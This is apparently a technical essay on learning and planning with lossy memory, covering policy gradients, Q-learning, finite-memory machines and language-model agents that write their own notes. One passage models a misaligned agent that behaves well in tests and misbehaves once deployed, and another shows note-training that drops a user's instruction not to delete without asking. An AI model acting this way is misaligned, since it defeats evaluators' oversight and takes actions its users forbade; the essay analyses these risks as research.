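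| Rule for the first step | Expected reward from stopping | a | b | Value of the best call | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop after both faces | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| go on only after heads | 1 | ½ | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| go on only after tails | 1 | 0 | ½ | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| go on after both faces | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Randomising cannot improve on these rules. If the agent stops after tails and goes on after heads with probability x, the total is 2 + x/2, which is highest at x = 1. Sinha and Mahajan prove more generally that randomising gains nothing once the rule can vary with time. The designer's value is a convex function of the distribution, so a mixture of rules never does better than the best deterministic rule.

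The designer's plan is time consistent for the designer, who remembers every rule chosen so far and learns nothing that could change the calculation. Suppose the designer has chosen to go on only after heads. When the designer chooses the second rule, a is ½ and b is 0, so "call heads" is still best.

After tails, the agent would still like to go on and call tails. The designer rejects this change because the new call would also apply after heads. When the agent makes the call, it cannot work out from "call now" which faces would have led there. To derive the right call it would need $\xi_2$, which depends on the first rule. Storing the policy solves this problem, but an agent that plans afresh cannot tell which of the two best plans it began. Under updateless decision theory, the agent would adopt the designer's point of view, which it can do only if it still knows the starting probabilities,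 the step number and how it breaks ties.

The method takes a lot of computation for all but small problems. With 4 actions and 10 agent states, the designer must compare 4¹⁰ deterministic rules (more than a million) at each step, for a continuous range of distributions. The designer also needs a full model of the environment, which a learning agent lacks.

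## What learning algorithms find when memory loses information

Without a model of the environment, a reinforcement-learning agent has to improve its policy by trial and error. Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly, while value-based methods such as Q-learning estimate the value of each action and pick the one with the highest estimate. When memory loses relevant information, the two approaches can learn different policies, and neither is guaranteed to find the best one.

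### Where policy gradients stop

Suppose a policy has adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network. The *gradient* of the expected payoff is the direction in which a small change of θ raises the payoff fastest, and training repeatedly takes a small step that way. For a fixed rule that acts on an agent state z, Sinha and Mahajan give the gradient as

$$\nabla_\theta U(\pi_\theta)=\sum_{s,z,a} d(s,z,a)\,Q(s,z,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid z)$$

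Here d(s, z, a) is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in agent state z while the environment is in state s, with each time weighted by $\gamma^{t-1}$ at step t. Q(s, z, a) is the expected discounted reward from s and z onward if the agent takes action a now and then follows its policy. The last factor is the change in parameters that makes action a more likely in z.

The simplest parameters are the action probabilities themselves. If D(s, z) is the discounted number of visits to s and z together, whatever the action, then d(s, z, a) = D(s, z) π(a | z). The derivative of log π is 1/π, so the probabilities cancel:

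$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial \pi(a\mid z)}=\sum_s D(s,z)\,Q(s,z,a)$$

The causal test with thirding beliefs is based on this derivative, when discounting is treated as a 1 − γ chance that the run ends after each step.

Training stops when no small shift of probability between actions has a first-order benefit. In every agent state that the policy visits, all the actions it uses then have the same derivative, and no unused action has a higher one. A policy that meets these conditions is a *Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) point*. Tewolde and colleagues proved in 2023 that in finite decision problems the KKT points are exactly the policies that pass the causal test with thirding beliefs, which they call *CDT equilibria*. Training can therefore settle on a policy that no single change improves, even if changing several choices together would improve it.

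### An example with two actions

Suppose that the agent that goes left or right twice has a blank memory both times, so its whole policy is one probability p of going right. As before, going right twice pays 2, going left twice pays 1, and a mismatch pays nothing. The expected payoff and its derivative are

$$U(p)=2p^2+(1-p)^2=3p^2-2p+1,\qquad U'(p)=6p-2$$

The payoff is lowest at p = 1/3, so gradient ascent moves p away from that point. If each step changes p by 0.1 times the derivative, and p must stay between 0 and 1, two nearby starting points on either side of 1/3 lead to opposite policies, p = 0 and p = 1.

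| Step | p, starting at 0.2 | Payoff | p, starting at 0.5 | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.76 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

At p = 0 the derivative is −2. An agent that always goes left thinks it is equally likely to be at its first or second choice. Going right only this time would reduce its payoff from 1 to 0, and multiplying that loss by the two visits gives −2. Going right both times would raise the payoff to 2, but the probability of this is p², which has no first-order effect at p = 0.

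If p starts at a random point between 0 and 1, a third of training runs end at the inferior policy. Restarting helps a lot here, since five independent starts would all fail only 0.4% of the time. A larger reward for going right twice also helps. If that reward were 200, only runs that start with p below 1/201 would end at the inferior policy.

Learning does worse on other problems. In the appendix to their 2026 paper, Tewolde and colleagues construct a family of problems in which learning leads to an almost worthless policy from nearly every starting point. In one of them, an agent that takes a certain action with probability x has an expected payoff of 10x¹⁰⁰ − 2x⁵⁰ + 0.1. Always taking the action yields 8.1, but if x starts anywhere below about 0.955, following the gradient leads to never taking it, which yields 0.1.

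### How hard the search is

No efficient algorithm is likely to avoid such traps in every problem. Tewolde and colleagues show that deciding whether any policy reaches a given expected payoff is NP-hard. It is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and all known algorithms for such tasks can take exponential time. The problem stays NP-hard with a single information set and at most three moves per run. It also stays NP-hard without absentmindedness, with two actions per information set and at most four moves per run.

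The search for a policy can remain hard even when one slightly worse than the best is acceptable. It is still NP-complete to distinguish problems where some policy reaches a target from problems where every policy misses it by a fixed margin.

Finding a CDT equilibrium is CLS-complete, which means that it belongs to the class CLS (*continuous local search*) and is at least as hard as every other problem in that class. CLS contains problems that one can solve by repeatedly improving a continuous score until no small change improves it further. A solution always exists, but reaching it this way may take an extremely large number of steps. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for CLS-complete problems, but they cannot be NP-hard unless NP equals co-NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

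The CLS result has two qualifications. Tewolde and colleagues prove membership in the class only for problems, such as the absentminded driver's, with an easily computed lower bound on how often the agent visits any information set it can reach. The result also concerns very high precision, where the number of correct digits is part of the task. For moderate precision ε, the number of steps gradient descent needs grows only as a power of 1/ε.

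So a learner can usually get close to some CDT equilibrium. Finding a good one is harder, because deciding whether any equilibrium reaches a target payoff is again NP-hard.

### How the search goes in practice

Worst-case results do not show how often algorithms get stuck on ordinary problems. In February 2026, Tewolde and colleagues published the first benchmark for decisions under imperfect recall, with 61 problems whose trees have between 86 and about 23 million nodes.

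Some of the problems model safety testing. An agent cannot tell tests from deployment, and evaluators deploy it only if it behaves well in every test. In a simple case, a misaligned agent gets 10 for misbehaving after deployment, 1 for behaving well there, and nothing if it misbehaves in a test. Suppose evaluators run a test with probability 4/5 and, if the agent passes, run a second one with the same probability. An agent that behaves well with probability x each time then expects

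$$(0.2+0.16x+0.64x^2)(10-9x)$$

The best policy is to behave well about 55% of the time, which gives a payoff of 2.43. Always misbehaving gives a payoff of 2 but is also a CDT equilibrium, and gradient training ends there if the policy initially behaves well less than about 2% of the time.

The detection problems resemble the game Battleship. Like the system that looks for blood donors, the agent searches for suitable candidates and forgets the unsuitable ones, but here the candidates are in groups within a network. The remaining problems are random trees with random payoffs, which reduce the risk that the chosen examples happen to favour one method.

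The paper compares an exact commercial solver, Gurobi, with several local methods. *Projected gradient descent* takes gradient steps and, when a step produces invalid probabilities, moves the result back to valid ones. AMSGrad is a variant that adapts its step sizes. *Regret matching*, a method behind some of the strongest poker programs, needs no step size. For each action, it keeps a running total of how much better that action would have done than the current policy, measured by the derivatives above. It then chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. A version called RM⁺ resets negative totals to zero.

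Suppose RM⁺ starts the absentminded driver with a 0.5 probability of continuing. The derivatives are 3 for continuing and 2 for exiting, and the average is 2.5. Only continuing has a positive total, 0.5, so its probability rises to 1. At that policy, the derivative for exiting is 2 above the average, which lowers the probability of continuing to 0.5/(0.5 + 2) = 0.2. The next two probabilities are 0.656 and 0.664, close to the best plan's 2/3.

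Each method had four hours per problem, or 12 for the three largest detection problems. The local methods ran from 12 random starts, and the paper reports the median. Gradient descent used the best of four step sizes for each problem, and AMSGrad used the best of 27 settings.

| | Gurobi | Projected gradient descent | AMSGrad | RM⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems on which it converged | 28% | 72% | 98% | 90% |
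| Problems on which it matched the best payoff found | 36% | 44% | 61% | 70% |
| Average rank for speed among eight methods | 8.0 | 5.1 | 3.4 | 2.7 |

A few individual problems show what lies behind the averages:

| Problem | Gurobi | Projected gradient descent | RM⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing, 34,000 nodes | 10.44 in 1 h 42 min | 10.44 in 4.9 s | 10.44 in 2.8 s |
| Testing, 4 million nodes | no policy found | 14.01 in 45 min | 14.01 in 7 min |
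| Detection, 2.2 million nodes | no policy found | 16.20, not converged | 16.36 in 3 h 13 min |
| Random, 42,000 nodes | 0.69, not converged | 0.55, not converged | 0.65 in 6 min |

On the testing problems, all the local methods reached the same payoffs, so regret matching's only advantage was speed. It reached higher payoffs mainly on the detection problems. Results on the random problems were mixed, and the exact solver sometimes found policies that every local method missed, as in the last row. Inferior equilibria can therefore lower payoffs outside specially built examples, although the loss on these problems was usually modest.

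Regret matching can also settle on a poor policy or converge slowly. Suppose the agent makes four choices with a blank memory and earns 16 for taking action A twice and then B twice. The best policy is to choose A with probability ½ each time, which is worth 1. If it starts at any other probability, regret matching jumps to always A or always B. Both policies earn nothing, but regret matching stays there because both are CDT equilibria. Gradient descent finds ½ if it starts close enough. *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025) proves that RM⁺ comes within ε of a KKT point in O(1/ε⁴) steps. Plain regret matching can take exponentially long.

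The benchmark measures consistency as well as reward, because an algorithm counts as converged only when no single deviation has an expected gain of more than about one millionth. But its algorithms are given the whole tree and compute exact gradients. A reinforcement-learning agent has to estimate everything from experience, and Tewolde and colleagues leave that case to future work.

### Q-learning and the behaviour behind the data

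Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(z, a) of what each action is worth in each agent state. After taking a in z, receiving reward r and arriving in agent state z′, it makes the update

$$Q(z,a)\leftarrow Q(z,a)+\alpha\Big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(z',a')-Q(z,a)\Big]$$

where α is a small learning rate. It doesn't wait to see how the run ends. It uses its own estimate for z′ instead, a shortcut known as *bootstrapping*. Meanwhile a separate *behaviour policy* μ may choose the actions that generate the data.

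If the agent state is an information state, the estimates converge to the same values whatever μ is, provided that μ keeps trying everything. With a lossy agent state, they depend on μ. Let ζ_μ(s | z) be the long-run share of visits to z during which the environment is in state s while μ is acting. Sinha and colleagues prove that Q-learning converges to the correct values for an imaginary environment in which z is the true state and the rewards and transitions are averages:

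$$r_\mu(z,a)=\sum_s \zeta_\mu(s\mid z)\,r(s,a)$$

$$P_\mu(z'\mid z,a)=\sum_{s,y'}\zeta_\mu(s\mid z)\,P(y'\mid s,a)\,\mathbf 1\{z'=\phi(z,y',a)\}$$

The shares ζ_μ are shares of visits, so they are thirding beliefs too. But they are the right beliefs for an agent that follows μ, and Q-learning may produce a policy quite different from μ.

In the coin problem, suppose the agent state holds only "heads", "tails" or "call now", and there is no discounting. If μ goes on more often after heads, most of the calls in the data follow heads, so calling heads looks valuable.

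| μ goes on after heads / tails | Share of calls that follow heads | Learned value of going on | Learned policy | Its actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 50% | 1.5 | stop after both | 2 |
| 60% / 40% | 60% | 1.8 | stop after both | 2 |
| 90% / 10% | 90% | 2.7 | go on after both, call heads | 1.5 |

No behaviour policy leads Q-learning to prefer either of the plans worth 2.5. Whether the coin shows heads or tails, going on leads to the same agent state, "call now". Q-learning therefore gives going on the same value in both cases, and the agent has no basis for treating heads and tails differently. A policy gradient can keep the best plan once it reaches it, because it credits each action with the reward actually received later in the run. When the agent plans to call heads, going on is credited with 3 after heads and 0 after tails.

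The policy in the last row would fail even the causal test, because an agent that follows it and sees tails expects a payoff of 0 from continuing but could get 2 by stopping.

The driver fares worse. If μ follows the best plan and continues with probability 2/3, the learned values are 1.6 for exiting and 0.6 × 1.6 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.36 for continuing. Q-learning therefore learns to always exit, which is worth 0. The correct value of continuing is also 1.6, but bootstrapping values the second intersection as if it were an average intersection. If μ continues less than a third of the time, Q-learning learns to always continue, which is worth 1.

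Sinha and Mahajan trace these questions to a 1994 paper by Satinder Singh, Tommi Jaakkola and Michael Jordan. It was the first to report that randomising and changing the rule over time can help when observations are lossy. It also proved that Q-learning on the latest observation converges if the behaviour policy does not depend on the observations. Later proofs established convergence for Q-learning on windows of recent observations, and then on general agent states.

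### Adding a clock

Periodic policies reduce some of this averaging. In Sinha and colleagues' algorithm, the agent keeps L tables of values and uses them in rotation. Each update bootstraps from the table for the next step, so data from different positions in the cycle stay separate. For the driver, a two-position clock that restarts with each trip would be enough for Q-learning to learn how to get home, with one table for the first intersection and the other for the second. The clock does not help with the coin problem, because the agent already knows which step it has reached.

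The periodic version also converges, but its limit still depends on the behaviour policy. Sinha and colleagues tested it on a problem with six hidden states, two actions, an observation that shows only which half of the states the agent is in, and a discount factor of 0.9. They tried three behaviour policies for each version, and the middle one always chose actions at random.

| | Best payoff in the class | Payoffs of the learned policies |
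|---|---|---|
| One fixed rule | 2.63 | 0, 1.06, 2.63 |
| Period of two | 6.79 | 6.79, 1.06, 0.53 |

The random behaviour policy gave the same result with or without the clock because it acts identically at both positions, so the two tables fill with the same averages. The third periodic behaviour policy is the first shifted by one step, and that shift alone reduced the payoff from 6.79 to 0.53. Sinha and colleagues say that how to choose a good periodic behaviour policy is unexplored. Longer periods make the choice harder. They also slow learning, because each table is updated only once per cycle.

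Ordinary Q-learning always recommends a deterministic rule. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* covers versions that add a reward for staying unpredictable, which practitioners often use to encourage exploration. These versions also converge, and their policies randomise, which helps in problems like the driver's. But the strength of the added reward determines how much the agent randomises, so the resulting probability need not match the driver's 2/3. The learned values also still depend on the policy used to gather the data.

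### Environments that respond to the policy

When an agent forgets, the value of an action can depend on the agent's policy. Going right once is worth more to the agent with the blank memory if it also tends to go right on the other visit. The same dependence arises without forgetting when people or other machines react to what they know about an agent. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of self-driving cars. A car that drives carefully on randomly chosen days may do well on those days. But if everyone knows that such cars are always careful, other drivers cut them off, which makes careful driving slower and less safe.

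Bell and colleagues study learners that estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. They prove that if such a learner settles on a policy, and its estimates are accurate in the limit, the policy must be *ratifiable*, meaning that every action it uses is the best available given how the environment responds to that policy.

Ratifiable policies can perform poorly. In one version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that takes only the opaque box with probability p gets 10p on average when it takes that box alone, and 10p + 5 when it takes both. Taking both always looks better by 5, so the learner can settle only on always taking both, which earns 5, whereas always taking only the opaque box would earn 10.

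There may also be several ratifiable policies. For example, two players might coordinate for the payoffs 2, 1 and 0 of the left-or-right example, with the second player drawing its action from the first player's policy. The ratifiable policies are then always right, always left, and right with probability 1/3. These are also the forgetful agent's CDT equilibria.

Some learning algorithms never converge on a policy. In *Death in Damascus*, an agent picks one of two cities and dies if Death, who can predict its policy, goes to the same one. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to pick each city with equal probability. A learner that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated value never does this, so it cannot converge. Learners that randomise more smoothly, and become greedy slowly enough, did converge in simulations of a similar problem. But Bell and colleagues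 construct a three-action problem in which such learners almost surely fail to converge, even though a ratifiable policy exists.

A learner could avoid the restriction to ratifiable policies by estimating the value of whole policies instead of single actions. Bell and colleagues mention this option but leave open how practical it is. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) takes a related approach to simple one-state problems. Its agent plans for the worst-case expected reward under its uncertainty about the environment, including how the environment depends on its policy.

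### Critics and recurrent networks

Many practical systems use *actor-critic* methods, in which an actor follows a policy gradient and a critic estimates the values used in that gradient. The gradient formula uses Q(s, z, a), but the agent doesn't observe s, so the critic usually learns values for z and a alone. If the critic bootstraps, its estimates are not accurate in the sense that Bell and colleagues require.

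In the coin problem, suppose the actor has found the best plan, which is to go on only after heads and then call heads. Its calls are nearly always right, so the critic values "call now" at about 3. The critic gives the same value to going on after tails, although the actor would then call heads and get nothing. Since stopping is worth only 2, the actor starts to go on after tails and so leaves the best plan. Sinha and Mahajan note that actor-critic methods are guaranteed to reach a local optimum when the agent sees the full state, but not in POMDPs.

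The memory in such systems is often a *recurrent neural network*, which updates a list of numbers after each observation. Sinha and Mahajan describe experiments that add a second training goal, penalising the network for errors in predicting the next reward and the next memory state from its memory. The penalty is λε² + (1 − λ)δ², where ε and δ are the two errors from the theory of approximate information states and λ sets their relative weight. The experiments used environments from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings.

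The extra goal substantially improved both recurrent Q-learning and a recurrent actor-critic in the larger and more complicated grids. It made no measurable difference when the critic had access to the true state during training, as is possible in a simulator.

These experiments compared performance and did not test consistency. A policy can score higher than another and still gain from changing a single action in some memory state. Experimenters could check for this directly in a simulator by saving the hidden states that occur with a given memory state, forcing one different action from each, letting the trained policy finish the run, and comparing the average returns.

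## Choosing what to remember

In the examples so far, the rule for updating memory was fixed, and planning or training could change only the actions. Often the agent or its designer can choose the update rule too. What to record then becomes part of the policy, and an agent that follows the best memory rule might still prefer to record something else when it updates its memory.

### A machine with a few memory states

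Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, asked how well an agent can tell which of two hypotheses is true if its memory can take only m values. The agent receives a stream of independent signals. After each one, it moves to its next memory state using a rule that depends only on its current state and the signal, and that may be random. Its memory state determines its answer. Wilson (2003), in *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, extended this problem so that the run stops with probability η before each signal. The agent, which has no clock, must then name the true hypothesis, H or L, and receives a payoff of 1 if it is right.

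Suppose H and L are equally likely, each signal is right 75% of the time, and η is 0.01. The agent has three memory states: low, middle and high. It starts in the middle, moves up after a signal for H and down after a signal for L. When the run stops, the agent names H in the high state and L in the low state, and tosses a coin in the middle. The remaining choice is q, the probability that the agent leaves an end state when a signal contradicts that state.

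Let f stand for the probability that the run stops in a given state when H is true. Balancing the ways into and out of each end state gives

$$\frac{f_{\text{high}}}{f_{\text{mid}}}=\frac{0.99\times0.75}{0.01+0.99\times0.25\,q},\qquad \frac{f_{\text{low}}}{f_{\text{mid}}}=\frac{0.99\times0.25}{0.01+0.99\times0.75\,q}$$

| Probability q of leaving an end state | Runs that stop in the middle | Right answers in the end states | Right answers overall |
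|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 75.0% | 74.8% |
| 0.13 | 4.8% | 88.3% | 86.5% |
| 0.5 | 13.9% | 89.5% | 84.0% |
| 1 | 23.7% | 89.8% | 80.3% |

An agent that never leaves an end state acts on its first signal and ignores the rest. One that leaves on every contrary signal has better evidence in the end states but is too often in the middle, where it can only guess. The best compromise is to ignore about seven in eight contrary signals.

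As η shrinks, runs get longer and the best q falls towards zero, but more slowly than η. In this example it is roughly √(2η). Wilson shows that with N memory states the share of right answers then approaches

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\right)^{N-1}}$$

where ρ is the reliability of a signal. For ρ = 0.75 the limit is 90% with three states and 98.8% with five. Hellman and Cover had found the lowest possible long-run error for any two hypotheses with prior probabilities π₀ and π₁:

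$$P^*=\frac{2\sqrt{\pi_0\pi_1\kappa^{m-1}}-1}{\kappa^{m-1}-1}$$

Here κ compares the strongest possible signals for each side. In the example, a signal for H is three times as likely under H as under L, and a signal for L is only a third as likely, so κ = 3 ÷ ⅓ = 9. With three states, the error is then 10%, in agreement with Wilson. The formula holds unless the prior favours one hypothesis too strongly for the size of the memory. In Hellman and Cover's version, which has no end date, usually no machine reaches this error exactly, because lowering q always reduces the error as long as q stays above zero, but setting q = 0 makes the error much larger.

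Randomising can therefore substitute for memory. Hellman and Cover (1971), in *On Memory Saved by Randomization*, proved that for any memory size there are problems in which every deterministic machine of that size barely beats guessing, while a two-state randomising machine is almost always right. Hellman (1972), in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes*, showed that in any one problem a deterministic machine can make up for its lack of randomisation with a fixed number of extra bits, however large its memory already is, so the saving is negligible when the memory is large.

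### Why no self wants to record something else

Each combination of a memory state and a new signal is an information set at which the agent decides what to record. Wilson proves that in the best machine, both these decisions and the final answers satisfy modified multiself consistency (the causal test with thirding beliefs). The agent therefore never gains by recording something different on a single occasion.

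In the example, with the best q, an agent in the high state gives H a probability of 0.884, and a signal for L lowers this to 0.717. Moving to the middle then reduces the chance of a correct final answer by 0.0315 if H is true and raises it by 0.0799 if L is true. The expected loss is 0.717 × 0.0315 ≈ 0.0226 and the expected gain is 0.283 × 0.0799 ≈ 0.0226. The agent is indifferent, so it has no reason to depart from a rule under which it moves 13% of the time.

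*Forgetful updating and stubborn decision-makers* (Hu, 2022) uses the same principle, and its *Online Appendix* proves it by extending Piccione and Rubinstein's argument from actions to memory updates. The appendix also derives the stronger property that an agent able to switch to any other memory state before the next signal arrived would stay in its current one.

Wilson's proof assumes a constant chance of stopping and no discounting. If the run has a fixed length, an agent may be able to infer from its memory state how many steps remain, and its general rule may not be the best one at that point. With discounting, late visits to a memory state count fully in the agent's beliefs but less in its payoff. Neither case contradicts the general theorem about optimal policies. The test can fail in these cases because Wilson's agent has beliefs only about which hypothesis is true. It works again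 if the agent also has beliefs about which step it has reached, with later visits discounted.

As with actions, a machine can pass the test without being optimal. Suppose a machine never leaves its first memory state and would name H in any state. It passes because H is as good an answer as L without evidence, and moving to another state would not change the answer, but it is right only half the time. The three-state machine above also passes but is not quite the best. Its success rate rises from 86.51% to 86.55% if the agent always names H in the middle state instead of tossing a coin, and leaves the high state with probability 0.14 and the low state with probability 0.125. No single change to the original machine would have achieved this.

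In the published version, *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing* (2014), Wilson describes the best machine as an equilibrium of a game in which a new player runs each memory state in each period. The *Supplement to "Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing"* (2014) uses this description to prove that an additional memory state has value. It adds a state that the old machine never uses and shows that an agent in one of the end states would strictly prefer to move into it. The old machine is therefore not an equilibrium of the larger game, so it cannot be optimal. The proof needs a condition on the signals and on η. When the condition fails and the prior leans one way, a third state can be worthless.

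### Biases of the best machine

An agent using the best machine makes systematic mistakes by the standards of an agent that remembers everything. In the three-state example, one signal for H takes the agent from the middle to the high state, where it gives H a probability of 88%. The signal justifies only 75%. The higher figure is right on average over all visits to the high state, most of which come after many signals, but the agent cannot tell an early visit from a late one. Wilson shows that when η is small, each move up or down changes the agent's belief as much as two signals should. After a long run of evidence, the agent is underconfident instead, because no state of the machine allows as much confidence as a full memory could justify.

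The order of the signals also matters. If a signal for H comes first and one for L second, the agent will probably end in the high state. If the order is reversed, it will probably end in the low state. With full memory, the two signals would cancel out. Early signals have the larger effect in short runs, and the latest signals have the larger effect in long runs.

Two agents' beliefs can even move further apart after the same evidence. Suppose each agent has four memory states, and one starts in state 2 while the other starts in state 3. Both see a signal for L followed by two for H. The first agent drops to state 1 and probably stays there, while the second drops to state 2 and then climbs to state 4. Wilson compares this with a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment read the same studies and most became surer of their original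 view.

When there are more than two kinds of signal and η is small, the best machine responds only to the strongest signal for each side. Suppose some signals favour H by three to one and others by only three to two. The high state is a more reliable sign of H if the agent can reach it only through a three-to-one signal. Waiting for strong signals takes time, but the delay does little harm if the decision is far away. An agent that expects to decide at the next step should use the weaker signals too.

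Hu examined which of these findings still hold when the decision may come soon. No finite machine can match an agent with unlimited memory unless a single signal can settle the matter. For example, suppose a crash proves a program faulty, while each clean test only raises confidence in it. If the agent is confident enough at the start, two memory states, "no crash yet" and "crashed", work as well as a complete record.

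Suppose that a sound program occasionally crashes too, perhaps because of a hardware fault. Hu proves that for any fixed η, and any prior that is not too pessimistic, the best machine with at least three states still treats a crash as final if false alarms are rare enough. After one crash, it moves straight to its lowest state and stays there whatever it sees next. Hu calls this *information stubbornness*. If testing goes on long enough, a sound program is almost certain to crash at least once, and the agent will then reject it however many clean tests follow. In Wilson's limit, by contrast, the best machine moves only one state at a time and always leaves its end states eventually. The results differ because Wilson fixes the reliability of the signals and makes the run very long, while Hu fixes the expected length and makes one signal very reliable.

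Very weak signals are still not worth recording in Hu's setting, whatever the value of η. But if two signals that favour the same side are almost equally strong, the best machine uses both. When it has to ignore some evidence, it ignores the weaker signal entirely before it starts to ignore the stronger one.

A machine that keeps updating its memory is also open to manipulation. *Strategic Learning with Asymmetric Rationality* (Liu and Miao, 2025) studies an agent whose signals come from an informant who always wants it to choose H. The informant cannot fake signals but can stop sending them at any time. Against Wilson's machine, or Hellman and Cover's, the informant waits until the agent's memory favours H and then stops. The agent's best defence is to make both end states permanent and to choose L if the signals stop before it reaches either one. This is equivalent to losing one memory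 state. In the three-state example, it lowers the best attainable success rate from 90% to 75%.

### Changing facts and costly memory

Old evidence is less useful if the facts change. Monte and Said (2013), in *The Value of (Bounded) Memory in a Changing World*, study an agent, such as a firm, that decides each period whether to make a product while demand switches at random between high and low. Suppose the right decision pays off 90% of the time and the wrong one 10%. If demand switches in at least 9% of periods, a firm with two memory states can do as well as one that remembers everything by acting on the latest result.

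Monte and Said also work out the best three-state machine among those that treat high and low demand symmetrically. If demand switches in less than about 4% of periods, this machine randomises in its end states, much as Wilson's does. At 1%, for example, it leaves an end state after 48% of contrary results. Between about 4% and 7.6%, it uses all three states without randomising. Above 7.6%, it doesn't use the third state, although a full memory would still be better than two states at rates up to 9%. At 8%, a firm with four states does slightly better than one with two, and a firm that has to use exactly three does worse than either. An agent may therefore need two extra memory states, rather than one, to do any better.

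A model can also penalise memory instead of strictly limiting it. *Optimally Imprecise Memory and Biased Forecasts* (Azeredo da Silveira, Sung and Woodford, 2020) models an agent that forecasts a series of numbers whose mean it doesn't know. The agent sees each new number exactly, but its only access to the past is a noisy record of what it knew one step earlier. The penalty grows with the record's precision, measured by how much information the record carries about that earlier state of knowledge.

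Suppose that the numbers are independent, and that their variance and the agent's initial uncertainty about the mean are both 1. Let λ, between 0 and 1, be the precision of the record. If σ² is the agent's uncertainty after one observation, its uncertainty before and after the next is

$$\Sigma=(1-\lambda)+\lambda\sigma^2,\qquad \sigma^2_{\text{new}}=\frac{\Sigma}{\Sigma+1}$$

With perfect memory (λ = 1), the uncertainty is ½ after one observation, ⅓ after two, and eventually approaches zero. With λ = 0.8, it never falls below 0.309. In the long run, the agent's estimate weights the newest number by 0.31, the one before by 0.17 and the one before that by 0.09, although all are equally informative about the mean. Azeredo da Silveira and colleagues use this to explain why people in forecasting experiments overreact to recent news.

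A designer can find the best precision by dynamic programming, because the uncertainty σ² depends on the memory rule but not on the numbers the agent happens to see. The designer can therefore choose the whole sequence of precisions in advance. The designer also chooses what the record contains. If successive numbers are correlated, the agent needs both its estimate of the mean and the latest number to forecast well, but the best record holds only one noisy combination of the two, however small the penalty for using memory.

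### Training a language model to write its own notes

A language-model agent that replaces its history with a note also has a memory update rule, which developers can train. A hundred words from a vocabulary of 10,000 allow 10⁴⁰⁰ different notes, far more than the number of memory states in the machines above. Finding a good way to use these states is a bigger difficulty than having enough of them.

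MEM1 and MemAgent, two systems from 2025, learn what to remember through reinforcement learning on the final result. MemAgent reads a long document in pieces, rewrites a fixed-length memory after each piece, and then answers a question from that memory. MEM1 carries a running summary from one turn of a task to the next and drops the earlier text.

Training of this kind treats the words of a note as actions. The model attempts the same task several times, writing its own notes along the way, and a checker scores each final answer. The training program subtracts the average score from each attempt's score. It then makes all the text in above-average attempts more likely, including the notes, and all the text in below-average attempts less likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 each, the average is 0.25. Every note in a successful attempt receives a weight of +0.75, and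 every note in a failed one receives −0.25. With R for the final reward, b for the average, and $x_k$ for the text that the model writes in context $c_k$, each attempt contributes

$$(R-b)\sum_k \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x_k\mid c_k)$$

Useless notes in successful attempts gain probability too, but over many attempts such accidents tend to cancel out.

The call that writes a note and the call that reads it receive the same reward, so they have no conflict of interest. They still have to agree on what the notes mean. Suppose that in the coin problem the agent must always go on to the call, and can leave itself one of two marks, A or B. It writes A with probability x after heads and y after tails, and it calls heads with probability u after reading A and v after reading B. A right call is worth 3, so the expected payoff is

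$$U=\tfrac32\,\bigl[1+(x-y)(u-v)\bigr]$$

If the mark doesn't depend on the coin and the call doesn't depend on the mark, the payoff is 1.5 and neither self can do better by changing alone. Training that starts exactly there stays there, but with almost any initial imbalance it leads to the full payoff of 3. A language model starts with a large imbalance because it already writes "heads" for heads and reads the word the same way.

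The trap becomes harder to leave if each mark carries a small penalty, as when training penalises long notes. Suppose that A is a written mark, B is a blank memory, and the reader ignores both. Writing a mark then brings a penalty and no benefit, so the writer does best to leave the memory blank, and the reader never gets a chance to learn what a mark could indicate.

The formula also gives the full payoff to an agent that writes A only after tails and reads A as meaning tails. A model could likewise write "tails" for heads and later read the word as heads without losing any reward. Shared reward gives the two selves a reason to understand each other, but not to write notes that a person could understand.

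A more serious limit is that training on task reward preserves only what the reward measures. Suppose a note has room for one of two facts: which database is in use, or the user's standing instruction not to delete anything without asking. Knowing the database raises the chance of success from 50% to 100%, which adds 0.5 to the expected reward. If the checker scores only the final answer, remembering the instruction adds nothing, and training will favour notes that omit it. If asking for permission sometimes causes an attempt to run out of time, training will favour omitting the instruction even when the note has room for both.

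Suppose the developers notice this and subtract 10 from the reward for every unauthorised deletion. If the agent would otherwise make one in 2% of tasks, remembering the instruction is worth 0.2, and the database still takes the space. The instruction becomes worth keeping only if that rate is above 5%. In each case, the self that writes the memory and the self that reads it agree on what to record, because both judge by the same reward. But a memory that holds everything relevant to the training reward can still lack information that matters to the user.

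## Language-model agents that summarise their context

When a task's history no longer fits in the model's context window, many deployed agents use a language model to summarise the work so far, then continue from the summary. Developers call this step *context compaction*. Every later decision depends on what the summary contains, including whether it keeps the user's rules.

### How an agent replaces its history

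*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that most popular coding agents share. The agent's program starts with a system prompt, which sets out the model's role and rules, and a list of tools for actions such as reading files and running commands. It adds the user's message and calls the model. If the reply requests a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. When a reply requests no tool, the program shows it to the user and waits for the next message.

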